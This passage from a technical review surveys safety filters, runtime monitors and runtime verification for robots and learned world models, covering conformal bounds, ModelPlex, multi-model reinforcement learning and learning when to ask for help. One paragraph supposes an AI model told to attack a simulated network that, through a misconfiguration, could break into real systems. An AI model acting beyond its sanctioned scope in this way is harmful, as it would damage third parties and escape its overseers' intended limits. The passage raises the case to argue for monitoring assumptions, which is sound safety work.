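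The filter adjusts the radius at each step. In the experiments, the target was to cover 80 per cent of errors. The filter sets the next radius to cover 84 per cent after an error outside the ball, or 79 per cent after an error inside it. This keeps the long-run share of misses near 20 per cent even if conditions change, and it requires no assumption about where the errors come from.

Cao and Bansal use held-out runs to cap the ball's radius so that it can't grow without limit. The guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new runs resemble the held-out ones. This guarantee is also weak over short periods. With the settings from their simulated arm, it allows misses on up to 47 per cent of the first 100 steps and about 32 per cent of the first 1,000.

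On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered away in time. A simulated arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. When the researchers changed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar. On a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, with images ten frames late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

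The method depends on prediction errors appearing early enough for the filter to react. The car sped up before it reached the obstacle, so the filter had a few steps to respond. If the first wrong prediction is about a forklift coming round a corner, the error may appear only when the forklift does, which may be too late.

### Planning with room for error

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) allow for prediction errors when planning, before the robot moves. A network learns the shape of the likely error around each prediction, and conformal prediction sets the size of that error. The planner then calculates a tube of possible latent states around the planned path, based on how these errors could accumulate while the robot corrects its course. It looks for a plan whose whole tube avoids the obstacles and stays in the region that the calibration data cover.

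For the tube to hold for T steps with probability 1 − δ, each step may fail with probability at most δ/T. For 95 per cent over 20 steps, each error set must cover 99.75 per cent of errors, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions. With fewer, the error set is infinite and no plan passes, as should happen when a planner has too little data.

Nath and colleagues tested 35 starts and goals per task and compared the method with the same planner without tubes and with the earlier filter that UNISafe extends. The table gives the share of runs without a violation:

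| Task | With tubes | Without tubes | Earlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| move an arm while avoiding certain joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| carry a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The method still reached the goal safely in 89 per cent of the rope runs, so its caution did little to reduce performance. The paper does not compare it with UNISafe. The method's guarantee assumes that errors during use are *exchangeable* with the calibration errors, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference.

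### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A bound on errors in latent space can't help if the encoder has dropped the obstacle. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies how many safe transitions a filter must then refuse in order to avoid hazards. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing all ten. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in such mixed cells. It is also the smallest share that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every recorded hazard.

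In their experiment, a planner steers a ball through a maze to a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze and shows up only in the camera image. The three filters use trained classifiers, which can also make distinctions within a cell. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each to accept about 2 per cent of all hazards:

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
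|---|---|---|---|---|
| the planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall and 11 per cent in a collision with the block. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6 and 1 per cent. A filter can therefore prevent most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached, at least in one simulated maze. No threshold could have achieved this with the planner's own latent state, because that state was almost identical wherever the block stood.

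Unlike UNISafe, these filters guarantee a limit on missed hazards. The guarantee comes from calibrating on labelled hazards, so it holds only on average and only for hazards like those in the calibration data. The filter on the planner's latent state missed 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused, but still met its 2 per cent target overall because most hazards involved walls, which it handled well.

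### When conditions differ from the calibration data

Conformal guarantees are weakest when the distribution shifts, which is when a robot is most likely to need them. Suppose a filter accepts 2 per cent of the hazards it was calibrated on. If a tenth of the hazards in deployment are of a new kind that it always misses, it will accept almost 12 per cent of all hazards.

The filter can itself cause such a shift, because each time it overrides an action, the robot may enter a state absent from the recorded runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their capped guarantee can fail for this reason if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave planner-proposed actions to future work.

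*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026), a position paper on models for power, cooling and chemical plants, sets a stricter standard. A model must either predict the consequence of every action it proposes within a certified tolerance or declare that it can't. Ghosh calls ensemble variance "a diagnostic, not a certificate", and accepts calibrated uncertainty with coverage guarantees as a weaker but useful form of verification. The strongest form is an error bound derived in advance from the model's structure. Engineers have had such bounds for decades, but for simpler models, each calibrated to one installation and reliable for only seconds ahead.

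Ghosh also points out that runtime checks are not new. A face-recognition system from 1991 rejected any image it could not reconstruct well from its stored face patterns. Hansen and Wang's re-encoding score uses much the same idea.

Several methods address distribution shift. Nath and colleagues keep the planner inside the calibrated region, which is sensible as long as the encoder doesn't map an unfamiliar scene into that region. Cao and Bansal's uncapped rule requires no assumption about the distribution, but it controls only a long-run average.

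Developers can also collect the missing data. Hansen and Wang let a robot seek out the actions with the highest re-encoding scores, gathering 50 runs in each of ten unfamiliar tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, random actions scored 0.12, the original model 0.28 and the model retrained on the new data 0.33. Data from experts or human players gave 0.36. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results support this for simulated tasks at one model size, but don't show whether it holds for much larger models or real robots. Collecting data this way also works only where the robot can safely try things out.

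### Unknown as failure or as a third verdict

UNISafe treats an unfamiliar transition as a crash in its calculation, which is the neural counterpart of worst-case modelling. One value function therefore covers both dangers, and nobody has to write separate rules for unfamiliar transitions.

The difference between an unfamiliar transition and a crash matters when no option is good. Suppose a robot can't stop in time and has a forklift in front of it and an unfamiliar aisle to its left. Both routes count as failures, so the fallback policy picks the one with the less negative margin. But the forklift's margin comes from a classifier, while the aisle's margin is disagreement multiplied by κ. The choice between a certain collision and an unknown aisle would therefore depend on κ, a scaling factor that nobody chose for comparing the two.

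Two runs of the reachability analysis could keep the verdicts apart, much as two ordinary checks do for a partial model. The pessimistic run is UNISafe's, in which an unfamiliar transition is a failure. In the optimistic run, a route ends successfully as soon as it reaches one:

| Pessimistic run | Optimistic run | Verdict on "the robot can stay safe" |
|---|---|---|
| can avoid failure | can avoid failure | true |
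| can't avoid failure | can avoid failure | unknown |
| can't avoid failure | can't avoid failure | false |

LatentSafe can't serve as the optimistic run, although it ignores unfamiliarity. It relies on whatever the model predicts past the boundary, which may be an imaginary crash as easily as an imaginary escape. Even with the right optimistic run, these verdicts would be estimates, because V is a learned approximation and both runs would miss the slippery patch.

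Seo and colleagues describe a simpler third outcome in an appendix, where the robot halts and asks for human help if the proposed action looks unsafe and the networks also disagree too much about the fallback action. In the Jenga task, the system kept working when the target block had a new colour, because the predictions were still reliable, but it halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

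## Checking the model during operation and acting on "unknown"

A verifier that works before deployment has only the model, so it can't detect a door that the modelers forgot to include. Once the robot is running, a program can compare the model with the robot's sensor readings. If the robot takes a step that the model rules out, the program has found an omission that nobody marked.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

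*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives this comparison from the safety proof. Its running example is a water tank that must never overflow. In each cycle, a controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f into or out of the tank. If the tank holds at most m litres and the controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε can't fill the tank before the next decision. A theorem prover can show that the model stays within its limits under this rule.

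The simplest monitor would check whether the level is above m, but by then the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex checks whether the model can explain the latest change. It finds the condition in three steps:

1. Write down the claim "some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones", with symbols in place of the measurements.
2. Simplify the claim with a theorem prover until only arithmetic is left.
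3. Drop the parts that are always true. The remaining parts depend on the measurements, and together they form the monitor.

If y is the new level after t seconds, the monitor for the tank checks that:

- f is between −1 (the fastest the tank can drain) and (m − x)/ε.
- y = x + f·t.
- x and y are at least 0, and t is between 0 and ε.

If the tank started at a level the proof covers and every observed step has met these conditions, the current level is safe. Each step could have happened in the model, so the whole run could have too, and the proof covers every run of the model.

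This guarantee ends at the latest measurement. Mitsch and Platzer therefore combine three monitors. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5 and the controller makes a decision every second:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| controller monitor | whether the proof allows the chosen flow | the controller requests 0.8 litres per second, but the limit is 0.5 |
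| model monitor | whether the new level fits the model | the model predicts 10 litres, but the sensor shows 10.2 |
| prediction monitor | whether a limited disturbance could cause an overflow | the real inflow may exceed the request by 0.2, so a request for 0.5 could lead to 10.2 litres |

In the second row, the alarm comes after the overflow. The prediction monitor would have prevented the overflow by rejecting any inflow above 0.3 litres per second. But it needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and somebody has to justify that limit.

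Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, ran a verified controller with monitors of this kind on ordinary robot hardware.

### The forgotten door and the fire exit

In the warehouse example, the modeller forgot the second door, so the model has only one transition out of the depot, and the verifier approves the robot. If the robot later leaves by the second door, no run of the model is consistent with its new position, so the monitor raises an alarm. The proof doesn't cover this run, and the verdict has to change from "true" to "unknown", even though the robot hasn't hit anything. A modeller can then add a transition from the depot to s⊥, the state in which everything is unknown. This marks the gap in the model, so the verifier will take it into account from then on.

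The alarm can sound only if the robot uses the door and the sensors can tell the shortcut from the corridor. A thousand trips through the corridor without an alarm show that the model fits those trips, but the model is still missing the door.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that their guarantee holds even if quantities irrelevant to the model and its safety condition, such as the temperature of the water, change arbitrarily. Monitors would be impractical without this property, because something irrelevant is always changing. But the same property means that the monitor never detects the blocked fire exit if nobody included exits in the model or the specification.

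### Keeping several candidate models

An alarm shows that a model is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for this by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At every step, the system does the following:

1. Discard each model that can't explain the latest observation.
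2. Find the actions that all the remaining models certify as safe.
3. Choose one of these actions, using any learning method.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. The controller can request a deceleration of up to 5 metres per second squared, but the brakes may deliver only a fraction p of it. The stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5p) metres:

| Candidate model | Stopping distance |
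|---|---|
| p = 1 | 40 m |
| p = 0.8 | 50 m |
| p = 0.5 | 80 m |

While all three candidates remain, the car has to start braking at least 80 metres from the obstacle. A gentle touch of the brakes would show which candidate is right. If p turns out to be 0.8, the car can then approach to 50 metres before braking. A second version of the algorithm favours informative actions like this one, but only among those allowed under every remaining model.

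Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control with an unknown factor like p, which changed at random between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and earned more reward than an earlier method, which crashed 204 times. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might or might not step onto a crosswalk. The system restored all the candidates before each part of the journey, because a model that is wrong about the intersection may be right about the pedestrian.

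These experiments always included the true model among the candidates. If the real p were 0.3, the car would need 133 metres to stop, and the first touch of the brakes would refute all three candidates. The published algorithm permits any action that all the remaining models permit, so with no models left it would permit every action. The safety theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a real system needs a rule for it. An empty set of models is clear evidence that the true model was left out, so the system should treat every action as unknown and switch to its fallback policy.

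The candidate models can differ in more than the values of unknown numbers. Fulton and Platzer generate them before deployment by changing a model and its proof together, for example by letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Each added model protects against another possibility but can also rule out actions, and the method needs at least one action that every remaining model permits.

### When the run so far settles nothing

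A system can also monitor a requirement directly, without a model of the world. *Runtime verification* is the usual name for this. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give such a monitor three possible verdicts:

- True if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement.
- False if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Inconclusive in all other cases.

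One of their examples is a program that must not start any parallel threads before it has finished initializing. The verdict is false if a thread starts too early and true once initialization finishes without one. Until either happens, it is inconclusive. Other requirements allow fewer verdicts:

| Requirement | Can a finite run prove it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| clear until delivered | yes | yes |
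| always clear | no | yes |
| eventually delivered | yes | no |
| returns to the depot again and again, forever | no | no |

For the last requirement, the verdict stays inconclusive however long the robot runs. The monitor might as well be switched off.

"Inconclusive" differs from the ⊥ that comes from a gap in a model. Even if a robot has perfect sensors and a complete record of its trip so far, "always clear" is inconclusive because the trip isn't over. Inspecting the shortcut could resolve a ⊥ in a partial model, but it would not change this verdict. An "unknown" about the next action is a good reason not to take it, but "always clear" is inconclusive during every normal trip, so a robot that stopped for that reason would never move.

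A monitor can reach a definite verdict sooner with a model, because the model rules out some continuations. If the robot is in a corridor that leads only to the delivery point, and the model excludes collisions in both places, the monitor can already judge "clear until delivered" true. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) reports experiments in which assumptions about a system led to earlier verdicts and allowed monitoring of requirements about events that the monitor couldn't observe. But if an assumption is false, a verdict that depends on it may be wrong.

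Missing sensor readings can also prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that represents a missing or imprecise reading as a symbol in a formula and solves the formula as more observations arrive. If a camera fails for a second, the monitor treats both verdicts as possible until later readings or a stated assumption rule one out.

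### Monitoring the assumptions that matter

Nobody can build a complete model of a busy road, but a car may need only a few facts about it to stay safe. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes finding these facts by analysing the car. The analysis should produce the weakest assumption about the environment under which the car meets its specification. The car's sensors must be able to check this assumption quickly, and it should fail well before the car violates its specification.

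In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second beside a lane of slow traffic and needs 40 metres to stop. Any of the slow cars might change lanes, and nobody has a model of their drivers. The self-driving car is still safe for the moment if the nearest one moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5. The others are beyond the braking distance, so they can do anything. The self-driving car rechecks its assumption about the two nearest cars every few milliseconds.

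Seshia worked out these limits by hand and calls the process tedious. It is also easy to get wrong. The example allows 2 seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes at a constant rate from that speed over 40 metres takes 4 seconds. The other cars would then have more time to move across, so the limits would have to be stricter.

For small problems, an algorithm can find the assumption. In another of Seshia's examples, a car has to follow a second car while a third may block its view, and a human driver can take over. The algorithm works as follows:

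1. Build a graph of all the ways in which the other cars could force a failure.
2. Look for sets of transitions that cut every route to failure at least T steps in advance.
3. Give each transition a penalty for interrupting the driver, and choose the set with the lowest total.
4. Assume that none of the chosen transitions will happen, and alert the driver if one does.

With T = 1, the method produced a list of three transitions to watch for. Seshia acknowledges that it doesn't scale to large problems, requires a road divided into cells, and uses a very simple model of the sensors.

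This approach can catch some hazards that nobody imagined. A limit on sideways movement applies to a car with a sleeping driver or a burst tyre as much as to one changing lanes, so the modeller doesn't have to list the causes. The sensors must still detect the object. Seshia replaces "no collision with any object" with "no collision with any object the sensors detect", and notes that this is sound only if the second implies the first.

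If nothing monitors an assumption, it can fail unnoticed. Suppose testers ask an AI model to break into a simulated network, but a misconfiguration has connected the model to the internet. If nothing checks the connection, the model could break into real systems while its instructions still describe a simulation. This could happen without any formal world model, because the false assumption is in the instructions.

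### Refusing, investigating or handing over

The right response to "unknown" depends on what else the system can do. Refusing the unknown action is best when a certified alternative exists. If the shortcut is unknown and the corridor is certified, the robot should take the corridor, and nobody has to make a rushed decision.

If the task depends on the unknown action, the system can gather data, as Delgrange proposes when a safety margin is shrinking. But the most informative action may be the dangerous one, such as driving into the shortcut to see whether forklifts use it. Fulton and Platzer's rule sets a sensible limit, which is to experiment only with actions that every remaining model permits. If no permitted action would reveal the answer, somebody has to inspect the place or install a camera.

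The system can also ask a human, who may have information that the model lacks. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends stating assumptions in a form that can be translated into an explanation for the operator. "The car ahead is moving sideways too fast" is more useful to a driver than "unknown". But a person takes time to answer, so the system needs something safe to do while it waits.

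#### When a fallback is certified

A fallback policy needs its own proof, and that proof also depends on a model. In ModelPlex, the fallback is an action from the verified controller, such as closing the inlet. An alarm from the model monitor means that what happened did not fit the model, which also casts doubt on the proof of the fallback.

The prediction monitor closes this gap when errors are small. If it approved the previous decision and the real disturbance was within the stated limit, the tank is still in a state from which the fallback is provably safe. If the disturbance was larger, the proof doesn't apply. Mitsch and Platzer describe the fallback without such a limit as a best effort to reduce risk, not a guarantee. The fallback policies of latent safety filters provide even weaker assurance of safety, because they rely on values that a network has learned.

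A good fallback should therefore depend on fewer assumptions than the behaviour it replaces. A robot that brakes relies on its brakes and the grip of the floor, but it doesn't need a map of the building. Braking isn't always safe, because a robot that stops in front of a forklift or a fire exit may cause harm. The proof has to cover every state from which the system might switch to the fallback.

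#### When the alarm comes too late

A model monitor compares observations with predictions, so it can react only after the first deviation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a monitor for systems with imperfect sensors can detect a model violation at the earliest possible point. According to the model, the system can then recover if the fallback acts when the violation starts.

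Monitoring works if the deviation from the model comes before the harm. A robot that enters an unmodelled shortcut may have several seconds before it meets a forklift. But if the first deviation is a fatal drug reaction or a public leak of a confidential file, the monitor can only record it. Before an irreversible action, the system has to decide whether to proceed, and it should normally refuse if the verifier returns "unknown".

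### Learning when to ask for help

Most learning algorithms try every action and recover from their mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails when some mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back.

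A mentor who demonstrates the right action removes this obstacle, but the agent still has to know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any agent either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

The agent can gradually stop asking the mentor under two further assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and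 the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

The word "total" matters because a standard guarantee only requires the average rate of mistakes to keep falling as the run gets longer. It might allow 100 expected mistakes in 10,000 steps, a rate of 1 per cent. If each mistake were a fatal crash, the agent would almost certainly not survive the run.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero.

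The guarantee may take an extremely long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall in reward over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To reduce the average shortfall per step to a tenth, the agent needs 10²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many for n = 1 and 10²² times as many for n = 10. These are worst-case figures and learning may be much faster in practice, but describing a camera image takes far more than ten numbers.

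Local generalization can also fail when the description of a situation omits a relevant fact without marking it as unknown. If a robot's description leaves out whether the floor is wet, the robot will do on a wet floor what its mentor did on a dry one, without asking. Another limit is that an agent that performs as well as its mentor will also repeat the mentor's mistakes.

### The cost of frequent unknowns

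The theory accounts for the number of questions but not the work of answering them. Suppose one person supervises 20 robots, each robot makes a decision every ten seconds, and 1 per cent of the verdicts are unknown. The robots will send the supervisor 72 questions an hour. If each takes a minute to answer, answering an hour's questions takes 72 minutes. To keep up, the supervisor would have to approve some requests without looking, and the safety case could no longer rely on human review. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop looking even when there is time.

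Seshia's penalty for interrupting the driver addresses part of this problem, because minimizing it yields the least disruptive set of warnings. Asking for earlier warnings makes the choice harder. A warning ten steps ahead gives the driver more time than one step ahead, but more of the situations that trigger it will turn out to be harmless.

Monitors based on exact models also raise needless alarms because real sensors and valves are never exact. A model that allows for ordinary errors reduces these alarms but makes the controller more cautious. Mitsch and Platzer add such allowances to the water tank model. Suppose the tank holds 9.5 of its 10 litres, the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 litres, and the real inflow may exceed the request by 10 per cent. The highest permitted inflow then falls from 0.5 to about 0.36 litres per second. The tank fills more slowly, but the monitor no longer triggers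 the fallback every time the sensor is slightly off.

Operators can further reduce the number of unknowns by recording the cause of each one and its answer. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision. If a supervisor confirms every day that the same aisle is clear, a sensor there would make the daily question unnecessary.
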